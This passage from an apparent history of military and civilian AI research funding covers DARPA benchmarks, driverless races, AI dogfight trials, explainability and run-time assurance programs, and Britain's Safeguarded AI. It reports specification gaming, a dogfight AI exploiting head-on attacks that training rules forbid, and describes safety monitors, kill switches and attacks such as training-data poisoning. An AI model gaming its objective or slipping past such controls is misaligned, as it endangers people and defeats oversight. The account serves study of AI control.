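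### Did benchmarks narrow AI research?

Koch and Peterson argue that the shared test eventually changed what counted as progress in AI. Scientists in most fields judge work by several standards, such as accuracy, simplicity, explanation and cost, and reach a verdict slowly through peer review and citation. A benchmark puts accuracy above the rest. Once researchers needed a record score to publish in the best places, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods". They call the result an "epistemic monoculture", in which almost everyone pursues one approach, ever-larger neural networks.

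Koch and Peterson base the argument on 45 interviews, archives, and an analysis of 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018. In 2012, a neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with an error rate more than ten percentage points below its rivals'. Papers on neural networks then multiplied, while papers on the main alternatives stayed level. The winning network resembled one from 1989 but was far larger and trained on graphics chips. Koch and Peterson also point to a chart, once common in machine learning papers, that plotted accuracy against the number of training examples and showed which methods learned from little data. Tables of final accuracy have largely replaced it.

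The timing makes it less likely that benchmarks alone narrowed the research. Koch and Peterson themselves describe the first 25 years of benchmarking as varied, with half a dozen families of methods popular at different times. Research narrowed when large datasets and cheap parallel chips gave one family a lasting advantage, and when companies with the most data and computers came to dominate the field. Benchmarks made that advantage visible and helped researchers justify adopting those methods. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* adds that neural networks also increased the reliance on benchmarks, because they are so hard to interpret that researchers had few other ways to judge them.

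Koch and Peterson also make DARPA's shift to scored tests sound too abrupt. They describe its leading AI researchers as having few obligations until the late 1980s, but the 1971 speech program had numerical targets, and Heilmeier was asking for "mid-term exams" by 1975. The new element in 1987 was that competing teams took the same exam and could not see it beforehand.

Some researchers defend benchmarks by pointing to how the field worked before them. Church and Hestness describe a field where personalities mattered more than facts, and where researchers told DARPA at the end of each grant that they had solved the problem and needed money for a harder one. When Church was preparing a paper on labeling nouns and verbs in 1988, people told him that this problem and the rest of grammar had already been solved. A hidden test makes such claims difficult to sustain. In *Perspectives on the State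 and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that without ImageNet the field might have taken many more years to accept neural networks, which carried a stigma. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* notes that practitioners even put test data online for everyone, breaking the rule that it should be hidden, and that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did".

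Scored tests also face good technical objections. *Position* (2026) cites research showing that the ranking of two methods can depend on the choice of test set, and that random variation between training runs can be larger than the reported improvement. Church and Hestness, who favor evaluation, fear that "mindless metrics" are replacing the empty debates of the past.

The drawbacks that Koch and Peterson list mostly concern explanation, energy use, privacy and bias. Explanation is the closest of these to control research, and DARPA's 1983 plan called for expert systems that could explain their advice. Researchers who stop asking why a program works will find it harder to predict when it will fail. But researchers, including those with generous grants from Licklider, had neglected control before benchmarks existed, so benchmarks cannot have caused the original neglect. At most, they gave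 researchers a new reason to continue it. Scores can also measure things other than accuracy. Koch and Peterson give safety as an example of a value that formal tests can put first, as clinical trials do.

### Driverless races

DARPA extended scored competition to outdoor driving in 2004, when it offered a prize for a vehicle that could drive itself across the Mojave Desert. Anyone could enter, and DARPA paid for results instead of proposals. It ran the race again in 2005 and moved to city driving in 2007.

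| Race | Course | Finalists | Finishers | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004, desert | 142 miles | 15 | None. The best vehicle went a little over 7 miles | $1 million, unclaimed |
| October 2005, desert | 132 miles | 23 | 5, one of them after the ten-hour limit | $2 million, to Stanford |
| November 2007, streets of a closed air base | About 60 miles | 11 | 6 | $2 million to Carnegie Mellon's team, $1 million to Stanford, $500,000 to Virginia Tech |

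DARPA said the 2004 race was meant to speed up the development of vehicle technology for military use. Nineteen months later, four vehicles completed a comparable course within the time limit. Stanford's vehicle, Stanley, averaged about 31 km/h over desert tracks, on a route that DARPA gave the teams two hours before the start. In 1987, the Autonomous Land Vehicle had averaged 14 km/h on its own test road. Google later hired several of the entrants to start its self-driving car project.

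In the desert races, the fastest vehicle to finish won, but a team could not race without showing that its vehicle had a working emergency stop. DARPA's officials had to be able to trigger the stop by radio, and the vehicle also had to have stop buttons on the outside for anyone standing nearby. An official followed each vehicle in a truck with a transmitter. Its two main commands were "pause", which halted the vehicle but left it ready to continue, and "disable", which shut it down.

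The rule was effective because a team could not sacrifice the stop for speed, as it might have done if stopping had been worth a few points. Officials used the pause command during the 2005 race, when Stanley came up behind one of Carnegie Mellon's vehicles. They paused Stanley twice to keep the two apart, then eventually paused the other vehicle to let Stanley pass. DARPA sensibly left these pauses out of the official times, since a team would otherwise have lost time whenever its vehicle stopped on command.

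The compulsory stop kept spectators safe, but a requirement that everyone meets does not produce much research. The prize money led to better perception and planning, but no team could win by building a stop that worked at longer range, through jamming, or behind a hill. In 1985 the Army researchers Leighty and Lane had called communications the weak link in robotic vehicles, yet little in the races gave anyone a reason to improve them. DARPA avoided the problem by putting a person in a truck close behind, which an army could hardly do on a battlefield.

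The 2007 race also required vehicles to obey California traffic law among other driverless vehicles and cars with human drivers. They had to keep to their lane, wait their turn at intersections and merge with traffic. DARPA's judges considered breaches as well as time, so keeping a machine within limits became part of what the contest rewarded. Lawmakers had already done most of the goal specification, since traffic rules long predated driverless cars and people had spent decades finding their flaws. Even so, vehicles from MIT and Cornell collided at low speed, though both finished the race.

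### Dogfights in the simulator

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) program began in 2019 and used dogfights, in which fighter aircraft maneuver against each other at close range. In August 2020, eight teams entered programs in a tournament of simulated dogfights. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then fought an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot in the simulator and won all five rounds without being hit.

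The simulation helped the program somewhat by always giving it the other aircraft's exact position, which no real sensor provides. The program also could not be killed by a mistake. It favored head-on attacks, firing just before the two aircraft passed each other. Air Force training rules forbid such shots because the aircraft could collide.

This was a textbook error in specifying a goal. The tournament rewarded damage to the opponent, and a program that had practiced for millions of rounds found that head-on attacks were a very good way to inflict it. Human pilots want to survive and have years of habits about safe distances, but the program had only the score and the simulator's rules. Some pilots might accept the risk of a head-on attack in a real war, so the tactic may even have been a good one. But nobody had decided to allow it, and the program used it because nobody had ruled it out.

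### Flying the X-62A

The program next moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 belonging to the Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base. ACE's software first flew it in December 2022, against simulated opponents and with simulated weapons. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but some differences from the simulator's predictions. In September 2023 the X-62A fought dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls these the first such tests in the air. DARPA continued the flights in 2024.

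Several arrangements kept the software within limits. A safety pilot sat in the cockpit and could take over. According to Edwards Air Force Base, machine learning had historically been prohibited in flight because of the risk and the lack of independent control. The pilot's switch was independent because it did not pass through the learned software, which therefore could not interfere with it. The X-62A, which was designed to imitate other aircraft, also had its own flight system that could disconnect experimental software that went outside set limits. The testers started with defensive maneuvers and worked up to attacks and head-on approaches.

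The developers also had to make the software follow the training rules that the 2020 winner had ignored, such as minimum distances between aircraft. According to FLYING Magazine, the software followed all of them. The simulated contest did not have these limits, but they became a requirement once a collision could kill someone. This supports the view that people attend to control when machines approach real use. It also shows that a sponsor can correct an objective quickly when it wants to, since the same program went from unrestricted head-on attacks to rule-abiding flight in about three years.

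The safety pilots never had to switch off the software during the dogfights, which is encouraging but weak evidence about rare failures. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports 21 test flights. If each flight had the same chance, *p*, of needing the pilot to step in, the chance of no interventions would be (1 − *p*)²¹, which is still about 5 percent when *p* is 13 percent. So 21 flights without an intervention cannot rule out, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, a system that would need rescuing about once every eight flights. The real uncertainty is larger, because the engineers kept changing the software between flights. A safety pilot who can switch off the software is a good safeguard against this uncertainty, but only on aircraft that carry one.

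Breaking Defense (2024) reports that officials, citing national security, would not reveal how often the software won. The program manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, said in an interview quoted in SlashGear's *A Human Pilot Battled An AI-Controlled F-16 In A Real Dogfight* that the purpose was "to demonstrate we can safely test these AI agents". Officials at Edwards thought that anyone who saw only a machine that could dogfight had missed the point.

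If Hefron's description is right, DARPA set out to demonstrate a form of control, and this is the clearest case so far of a demonstration helping control research. But officials who decline to give the score have an incentive to talk about something else, and safe testing is a more modest goal than safe use. Much of the control also came from the safety pilot and the aircraft, which the Test Pilot School had been flying for three decades, rather than from new research on the software. Still, the program could not have made its flights without these safeguards, so its managers had strong reason to take them seriously.

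### Measuring a pilot's trust

Raising pilots' trust was one of ACE's stated aims. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024) describes four years of work to refine AI for air warfare and convince airmen that it could perform safely and reliably. The software was meant to handle the close fighting while the pilot managed a larger battle. This was a version of the Pilot's Associate in which the software did more of the flying.

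To measure trust, researchers at the University of Iowa flew pilots in a two-seat L-29 training jet. A safety pilot in the other seat moved the controls as the software directed, so that the software seemed to be flying. The pilot being tested did a battle management task on a screen while sensors recorded physical signs of stress and where the pilot was looking. Pilots who trust the software concentrate on the screen instead of repeatedly glancing outside to check on the maneuvers.

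This is better than a questionnaire because people do not always know how much they trust a machine. But it measures only whether pilots rely on the software, not whether they should, so it cannot detect the blind belief that French researchers warned about at Ingolstadt in 1990. A good test would compare the glances with the software's errors and reward pilots for checking when the software was likely to fail.

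### After ACE

DARPA's next air combat program, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, deals with several aircraft fighting at distances where the pilots cannot see their opponents. It is also meant to fly on F-16s. Part of the research is on simulations that track the uncertainty in their predictions, which would help with the gap between simulator and aircraft that ACE's testers found. Trust is harder to measure by ACE's method in long-range combat, because the pilot can see little of the fight from the cockpit.

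The Air Force is meanwhile buying Collaborative Combat Aircraft, armed drones that accompany piloted fighters. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reported that ACE's results would inform the drones' development and that the Air Force expected to field more than a thousand of them within a decade. General Atomics' prototype first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's in October. By early 2026 the Air Force was testing software from Collins Aerospace and Shield AI to fly the prototypes. Shield AI had bought Heron Systems, the winner of the 2020 tournament, in 2021.

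The drones have no seat for a safety pilot. To stop one, somebody on the ground or in another aircraft has to send a command over a radio link that an enemy will try to jam. The alternative is for the drone to carry a separate system that can overrule its software.

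## Programs that made explanation and assurance the goal

In May 2017, DARPA launched Explainable AI, a four-year program to build machines whose decisions people could understand. In 2018, a year before its air combat program began, the agency started Assured Autonomy, which funded research on systems that can overrule a machine's learned software. These two programs are the best test so far of whether DARPA's way of funding research leaves out the question of control. They had program managers and scheduled work, as Strategic Computing did, but their goals were about control.

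### The design of Explainable AI

Since the 1983 plan, DARPA had wanted AI systems that explain themselves. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that early systems' explanations fell short of what users needed and that the systems often failed in real conditions. The neural networks that later replaced them have no list of rules to print as an explanation.

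David Gunning managed the program at DARPA, and David Aha led its evaluation at the Naval Research Laboratory. They write that the machines had to keep performing well while giving explanations that helped people understand them, trust them to the right degree and manage them. These aims seemed to conflict, because the most accurate methods were often the hardest to explain. Gunning and Aha illustrate the conflict with a graph that they call "notional", meaning that it does not plot measurements.

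The Explainable AI program was organized around milestones from the start. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), presented at a briefing for applicants, outlined a call for proposals with sections on evaluation, schedule, milestones and deliverables. The first phase lasted 18 months and the second 30, with three rounds of evaluation.

Eleven teams built explainable systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. Mark Stefik, who had assessed the Strategic Computing plan in 1985, led the team at the Palo Alto Research Center. The teams tried three general approaches:

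- **Deep explanation** changes a neural network so that people can interpret parts of it. Raytheon BBN, for example, matched parts of a network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that the system could give these as its reasons for calling something a bicycle.
- **Interpretable models** use methods whose structure people can read, such as decision trees.
- **Model induction** leaves the original system alone, experiments with it from outside, and works out a simpler model that behaves in roughly the same way.

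The experiments were designed to test both aims. People did the same task with an ordinary AI system and with an explainable one that gave no explanations, partial explanations, or full ones. If, for example, analysts labeled 80 of 100 video clips correctly with the ordinary system, 77 with the explainable system when its explanations were off, and 85 when they were on, the redesign would have lowered the score by three clips and the explanations would have raised it by eight.

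DARPA had five measures of whether explanations worked: the user's satisfaction, understanding, performance, trust, and ability to find and correct the system's errors. It labeled the last one "extra credit", although correction is the closest of these to control. A team could therefore do well with a machine that people understood but could not correct.

### Showing people what an agent values

Oregon State University's team studied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn as many points as possible. Such a program usually estimates one number for each possible action, the total points it will earn afterward. These numbers show which action the program will choose but not why.

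The team split the number into parts. If there are six types of reward, the program makes six estimates for each action and adds them up. In symbols, the value of action *a* in situation *s* is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*₁(*s*, *a*) + *Q*₂(*s*, *a*) + … + *Q*₆(*s*, *a*).

The program still picks the action with the highest total, but a person can see each part as a bar on a chart.

Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. A program controlling a tank can attack either of two enemy forts, and there are no friendly forts nearby:

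| Expected reward | Large fort | Small fort |
|---|---|---|
| Damaging the enemy | +40 | +30 |
| Destroying the enemy | +90 | +70 |
| Damaging friends | −50 | −45 |
| Total | +80 | +55 |

The totals look reasonable, and the program attacks the large fort. But the bars show that the program oddly predicts a large penalty for harming friends when it attacks an enemy.

The Oregon State program did have this flaw. During training it had made some moves at random, as such programs must to learn what works, and some of those moves hit its own side. The random moves stopped after training, but the program's estimates still included losses from future accidents.

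Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested the reward bars on 124 people without AI training. One group saw only the game. The other three also saw the bars, maps of which parts of the game influenced the program's decisions, or both. Everyone tried to predict each of 14 decisions before seeing it, then wrote a description of how the program worked.

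People who saw both kinds of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither. Only eight participants noticed the exaggerated fear of harming friends. All eight had seen the reward bars, so the bars may have helped, but most of the roughly 60 people who saw them still missed the flaw.

The prediction results were less encouraging. Each decision had four options, and on some decisions all four groups did worse than the 25 percent expected from guessing. On three others, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best. Some participants tried to take everything on the screen into account, although a simple rule such as "it attacks the weakest enemy" would have given the right answer. The group with both explanations also ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

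Being able to predict what a machine will do probably matters more for control than being able to describe it. An operator who can describe a machine well in general terms but cannot predict what it will do next may not know when to stop it.

The team later adapted the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s to learn from exercises, into a procedure for using explanations (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021, *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*). Users first say what they think the program should do. They then watch what it does, study the explanation, and write down why it acted that way and what they would change.

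In the final study, people who used this procedure submitted an average of 13.2 reports of flaws in the program's reasoning, compared with 6.3 for people who had the same explanations without the procedure. The first group also found more of the ten known flaws, and a larger share of its reports were correct. The flaws had arisen naturally in training, which makes the test more realistic than one with planted errors.

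This result is useful for control because people without AI training found faults in a system before relying on it. The procedure is less useful for goal specification, because one of its first steps is to tell the user the program's objective. The user then looks for bad reasoning in pursuit of that objective.

### An agent that had memorized its game

Charles River Analytics, a company working with two universities, set out to explain a program that played the arcade game Amidar about as well as a person. The program made moves that seemed clever, such as heading toward an enemy and turning into a side street at the last moment. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, wanted to explain such moves by finding out what would have changed them. If the program turned west to avoid an enemy, it should have kept going straight when the enemy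 was not there.

The researchers could not get sensible answers, and after much debugging they began to suspect that the fault was in the program they were explaining. They removed enemies, moved the player, and marked parts of the board as visited. The program's score fell sharply each time, even when the change made the game no harder. It had memorized good moves for familiar situations but had no general rule for choosing them. The team compared it to an actor who leaves the room because the script says so.

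The program was a success if measured only by its score. The researchers discovered its weakness because DARPA was paying them to explain the program. This is good evidence that changing what a sponsor rewards can change what researchers learn, even when the schedule stays the same.

Other learning methods had the same problem to some degree. In CoinRun, a game that can generate many different levels, one method succeeded on 90 percent of new levels and another on 80 percent after each had trained on 10,000 levels. Training on varied examples helps, but a 10 percent failure rate in new situations would be poor for a vehicle.

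Choosing among correct explanations can be hard. The team borrowed an old puzzle about flowers that died because nobody watered them. The flowers would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen of England had watered them. People consider only the gardener relevant, but the team had no general way to make software rank possible explanations as people do.

For their main user study, the researchers built a small game within the strategy game StarCraft II. Each player defended a base with two groups of marines and could hand one group over to an AI helper. The researchers made the helper fail in about a third of the attacks, according to hidden rules. Under one rule, it stopped shooting if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines.

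After studying the explanations, players got better at deciding when to use the helper. Some also moved their own marines to draw enemies out of the area where the helper would fail. The team found no significant improvement without explanations. These results favor explanation, but the planted failures followed simpler rules than most real faults do. The helper was also too complex to explain during play, so people studied recordings after the game with an experimenter's guidance. A pilot might use explanations this way before a flight, but not during combat.

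Some players understood correct explanations of the helper's failures but rejected them because no human would fail that way. Others described the helper as overwhelmed or scared of big enemies when it was following a simple rule. The team suggests that a simpler and less capable AI may sometimes work better with a person, because the person can learn what to expect from it.

### Did explanation work?

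Both teams found that explanations could help people under the right conditions, including enough time, guidance, and an explanation suited to the task. But the teams were judging their own research, and they were only two of the eleven that built systems. Results from outside studies are more mixed.

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 people in which explanations made users more likely to accept the AI's decisions, including wrong ones. The French researchers at Ingolstadt had worried about this blind belief. The review also cites a survey of user studies whose results on trust, understanding and performance were inconsistent, mainly because researchers had measured them in different ways. At a 2025 seminar recorded in *Explainability in Focus*, the computer scientist Simone Stumpf gave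 a talk called "Why are so many studies measuring XAI wrong?"

The evidence on the second aim, preserving performance, is limited. Charles River mostly added explanations to existing programs without redesigning them. This avoided any loss of performance but left the conflict between accuracy and explanation unresolved.

The Explainable AI program therefore did not produce a machine that could reliably explain itself. But it did produce research on control, including negative results, while working to milestones and running tests. The program's design helped, because teams could choose their own test problems in the first phase and did not have to impress visitors with a truck demonstration.

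### Assured Autonomy and the trusted controller

An explanation helps only if someone has time to use it. The Assured Autonomy program dealt with machines that might have to stay safe without a person's help. It funded tools for checking learned software during design and ways to keep a vehicle safe if the software later failed.

The second approach is called run-time assurance, and it has four parts:

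1. A learned controller normally runs the machine.
2. A monitor checks whether the machine is getting close to a safety limit.
3. A simple, trusted controller can bring the machine to a safe state.
4. A switch gives the trusted controller command when the monitor detects danger.

Engineers do not have to prove the learned controller correct if they establish that the other three parts work, and those parts can be small and conventional. The security kernels of the 1970s relied on the same idea. DARPA did not invent run-time assurance, and an industry standard for using it on uncrewed aircraft already existed by 2017.

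Boeing supplied an experimental aircraft that used a neural network and a camera to stay on the center line while taxiing. The difficulty is deciding when a trusted controller should take over from the network. If the controller waits until the aircraft reaches the edge of the runway, the aircraft will not be able to stop in time.

Suppose the aircraft must stay within 10 meters of the center line, and the trusted controller simply brakes. Let *d* be the aircraft's distance from the line, *e* the largest likely error in measuring it, *v* the speed, *t* the delay before braking starts, *b* the braking rate, and *θ* the angle at which the aircraft is heading away from the line. The aircraft will travel *vt* meters before it starts to brake and another *v*²/2*b* meters while braking. Only part of that distance takes it sideways. The switch should therefore act as soon as

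*d* + *e* + (*vt* + *v*²/2*b*) sin *θ* ≥ 10 meters.

Suppose a shadow on the runway misleads the network, which starts steering the aircraft away from the line at 10 degrees. The aircraft is moving at 8 meters per second, the delay is half a second, and the brakes slow it by 2 meters per second every second. It travels 4 meters during the delay and 16 while braking, and those 20 meters carry it about 3.5 meters sideways. With half a meter allowed for measurement error, the trusted controller has to take over when the aircraft is 6 meters from the line, and it can do so without any information about shadows.

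At twice the speed, the aircraft needs 72 meters to stop and would move 12.5 meters sideways, so braking would come too late even if the aircraft started on the center line. The monitor would have to limit the speed or brake at a smaller angle. But a cautious monitor will sometimes stop an aircraft that the network would have steered back by itself.

Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft electronics, built a system of this kind around Boeing's. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) explains that existing methods could not verify or certify aircraft systems with learned parts. The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal describes videos from the program's first phase in which the learned part has a simulated defect and the monitor intervenes to keep the aircraft safe. This demonstration of control has a weakness similar to that of the land vehicle's driving demonstrations.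 The engineers chose the defect, so the result does not show how the system would handle a failure nobody anticipated.

Researchers also tried to anticipate failures. According to ExecutiveBiz, Boeing worked with the University of California at Berkeley, Collins and the contractor SGT on a toolkit called VerifAI. The Berkeley researchers used it to find situations in which Boeing's taxiing system failed and diagnose the causes. In January 2020, DARPA reported progress on air, land and underwater vehicles, with evaluation teams led by Boeing, Northrop Grumman and an Army vehicle center.

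Run-time assurance fits milestones well because a team can state a limit, create a fault and see whether the machine stays within the limit. For the same reason, it leaves most of goal specification to somebody else. The monitor in the example would let the aircraft taxi down the wrong runway as long as it stayed within the limit. Run-time assurance also needs a safe state, such as standing still. An armed drone over a city may not have one, since turning back, circling and landing can all be dangerous. Somebody has to decide before takeoff which is least bad.

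### AI Quantified, SABER and ASIMOV

DARPA's newer programs aim to measure AI systems more rigorously. In June 2024, the agency invited proposals for AI Quantified, a program to find mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can do (DARPA, 2024). DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* criticizes the usual practice of testing AI systems with quizzes designed like those for people. A system that answers a question correctly may get it wrong when someone rewords it, so a good score does not guarantee good performance elsewhere. Charles River's program had the same problem when the researchers changed its game.

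The program has one group of researchers working on theory and another testing it on real AI models, with help from NIST, which also helped with DARPA's speech tests. In the solicitation, which HigherGov's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* reproduces, DARPA asks for ways to assess capabilities "without access to internals". Such methods would suit a buyer who cannot inspect a company's model, but they move away from Explainable AI's interest in what happens inside the model. GovConWire's *Diving Into 3 Key DARPA AI Programs* names Patrick Shafto as the program's manager. He had led the Rutgers team in Explainable AI, so he trained in control research before taking a job where he could put more of it on DARPA's agenda.

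Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) announced a $3.7 million contract to build AI Quantified's evaluation tools. The announcement came in December, a year and a half after the call for proposals, and it is too early to judge whether the guarantees are achievable.

SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) deals with enemy attacks on the AI itself. An enemy might tamper with the AI's training data, or put a pattern on a vehicle designed to make the AI misidentify it. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness*, researchers have usually tested such attacks in conditions much more controlled than a battlefield, and the risks to deployed systems "remain largely unknown". The program will create an AI red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses.

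ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program* reports that the program's team will test autonomous air and ground systems that could enter service within one to three years. Nathaniel Bastian, the program's manager, told DARPA that nobody had a well-developed way to assess AI systems already on the battlefield. The armed forces had therefore started using these systems before they could properly test them against an enemy. The program is under way, and SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists an award to the defense company BAE Systems on 1 February 2026.

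The third program is ASIMOV, or Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values. The name refers to Isaac Asimov, whose laws had also inspired Weld and Etzioni. DARPA's *ASIMOV* describes measuring both how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it. For example, a drone might be ready to attack a radar in an empty desert but not one beside a hospital, even though the flying and aiming are the same.

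By December 2024, DARPA (2024) had awarded seven contracts under its ASIMOV program, each for a different approach to evaluating whether autonomous weapons can follow human ethical norms. ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025) reports that Arizona State University and the University of New South Wales share one contract. The company CoVar received $8 million. Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* describes ASIMOV as a 24-month program and compares its planned benchmarks to technology readiness levels, a widely used scale of how mature a technology is. If the 24 months began with the first contracts, the program would finish around the end of 2026.

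ASIMOV comes closer to goal specification than anything else in DARPA's recent work. To score a drone's choice as right or wrong, someone has to turn a principle such as "avoid unnecessary harm to civilians" into a statement that applies to particular cases. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military takes on question of when AI is the right thing to* says the program is meant to create an "ethical autonomy language" for this purpose. People could use such a language to specify a machine's objectives as well as to test it.

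But the language is for testers, since ASIMOV's stated aim is to measure systems. It does not require anyone to build a machine that can work out from a commander's instructions what the commander would want. Training a weapon to score highly on the benchmark is also risky, because the weapon may learn whatever the test happens to reward, just as the winner of the 2020 dogfight tournament learned to attack head-on.

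AI Quantified and SABER examine what a system can do and how an enemy might break it. Neither focuses on goal specification, although SABER could discover faults caused by a badly stated objective. SABER mainly tests finished or nearly finished systems, while AI Quantified also funds new theory.

DARPA has recently begun to use the word "control". In 2026 it launched AI Forge with the National Science Foundation, and SamSearch's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Program to Enhance National Security* lists the program's three subjects as interpretability, control and resistance to attack. DARPA also has an Information Processing Techniques Office again, as it did in Licklider's day. NJIT's *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* lists "trustworthy, understandable AI" among the office's priorities. These are statements of intent, but the 1983 plan had nothing equivalent.

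### What DARPA spent

A fair comparison would set the full cost of each assurance program beside that of each program to build new capabilities. Gunning and Aha describe Explainable AI at length but do not give its cost. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) gives figures for several capability programs that ran at the same time. The table totals these figures over three fiscal years, using requested amounts for the last year, and lists the known contracts from the newer assurance programs below the totals.

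| Work | Purpose | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-Hunting at Scale | Detecting attacks on large networks | $61.7 million | Fiscal 2018–20 |
| RF Machine Learning Systems | Radios and radars that adapt to their surroundings | $57.5 million | Fiscal 2018–20 |
| Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyber-adversary Systems | Software agents that disable hostile programs on other people's computers | $56.7 million | Fiscal 2018–20 |
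| ASIMOV, CoVar's contract | Measuring ethical difficulty and readiness | $8 million | 2024 |
| AI Quantified, Kitware's contract | Evaluating AI models | $3.7 million | 2025 |

The first three rows cover whole programs and the last two cover single contracts, so the table does not show that DARPA spends less on assurance. If all seven ASIMOV contracts were as large as CoVar's, they would total $56 million, about as much as each of the capability programs, though the other six may well have been smaller. All these amounts are small compared with DARPA's budget, which was $3.5 billion in fiscal 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency*.

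The division between capability and control is also less clear than the table suggests. The software agents in the third row enter other people's computers, and DARPA wanted them to be "safe and reliable" and to cause as few side effects as possible. For 2020 it planned to evaluate their behavior in contained environments. In 1994, Weld and Etzioni had asked for agents that avoid side effects, and a quarter of a century later DARPA made this a requirement in a program with a different main purpose.

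### Britain's Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a civilian agency modeled on DARPA, and it likewise gives program directors a great deal of freedom. Its Safeguarded AI program has £59 million to fill a gap in control research. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, "very little R&D effort" had gone into methods that give numerical guarantees of safety.

The program's original thesis, from early 2024, was that advanced AI could do economically valuable work, with strong guarantees, in safety-critical settings. People would write a formal description of the world and a specification of what they wanted. AI would then produce a solution and a proof that it met the specification, and a simpler program would check the proof. As with run-time assurance, people would not have to trust the complicated part, which here was the AI.

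The arrangement depends on the specification, so ARIA funded research on it directly. One part of the program was to create a language for writing specifications. ARIA also paid six teams from fields such as economics, law and philosophy to study how specifications could reflect social values. This research dealt with goal specification more explicitly than anything in DARPA's programs.

In June 2025 ARIA offered £18 million for a single team to develop the machine learning that the program needed (DevelopmentAid, *Safeguarded AI Programme*, 2025). That November it dropped the plan shortly before applications closed. ARIA (2025) explained that AI companies' models were improving so quickly that many of the required abilities would probably arrive without its help. The program's leaders had also thought it more likely than not that they would reject every applicant. ARIA moved its effort to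 tools for writing specifications and checking proofs.

An agency that gives a few people so much authority can easily make changes of this kind. In this case the changes favored control research, because ARIA cut work on making AI more capable and kept the work on checking it. But such research is also vulnerable, because the same people could have made the opposite choice just as quickly.

The program has since changed leaders and narrowed its focus, and ARIA now particularly emphasizes cybersecurity. *Safeguarded AI*, the version of the thesis by the new director, Ammann, explains how the original aims evolved. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to find out whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. It says the targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The program was still inviting proposals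 in the summer of 2026.

Security is a sensible place to start because engineers have been writing specifications for it since the 1970s, people already know fairly well what they want from it, and a proof can prevent harm. Proving that a phone's software is secure is less relevant to the harder problem of expressing social values in a specification. ARIA's program has also moved toward goals that are easier to state and check, even though ARIA does not have to supply an army or prepare a battlefield demonstration.

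ARIA hopes guarantees will eventually let people use AI safely in work that now requires a human in the loop. The specification would then have to cover everything that person now notices, including when following the instructions would be a mistake.

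## Pentagon rules on human control and the push for faster adoption, 2012–2026

The Pentagon issued its main rule on human control of autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. In June 2026 President Trump ordered another update. The Pentagon's rules and the president's order assign many duties, but none of them sets aside money for research on controlling intelligent machines. That counts against one simple explanation for the gap in DARPA's research, which is that nobody in authority required such machines to be controllable. If that was the obstacle, a formal requirement should have brought money for control research.

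### Which weapons need approval

The central rule of the Department of Defense's current directive, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2012 version, *DoDD 3000.09*, has the same wording. The directive permits autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated, so a person does not have to approve every shot. People can exercise their judgment earlier, when they decide where to send the weapon, what it may attack and how long it may search. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

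Neither version defines "appropriate levels", as the Arms Control Association pointed out about the 2023 text. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguities of 2012. Engineers can't test a weapon against an undefined standard. Some flexibility still makes sense, because the crew of a ship under missile attack has far less time to think than the operator of a drone looking for a parked truck.

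Some autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

| Weapon | How the directive classifies it | Senior review |
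|---|---|---|
| A missile that an operator fires at one particular formation of tanks | Semi-autonomous, because a person chose the target group | No |
| A drone that searches a valley for any tank of a certain model | Autonomous, because a model of tank is not a specific target group | Yes |
| A gun that shoots down missiles attacking a crewed ship, while an operator watches and can stop it | Autonomous, but supervised and defensive | No |
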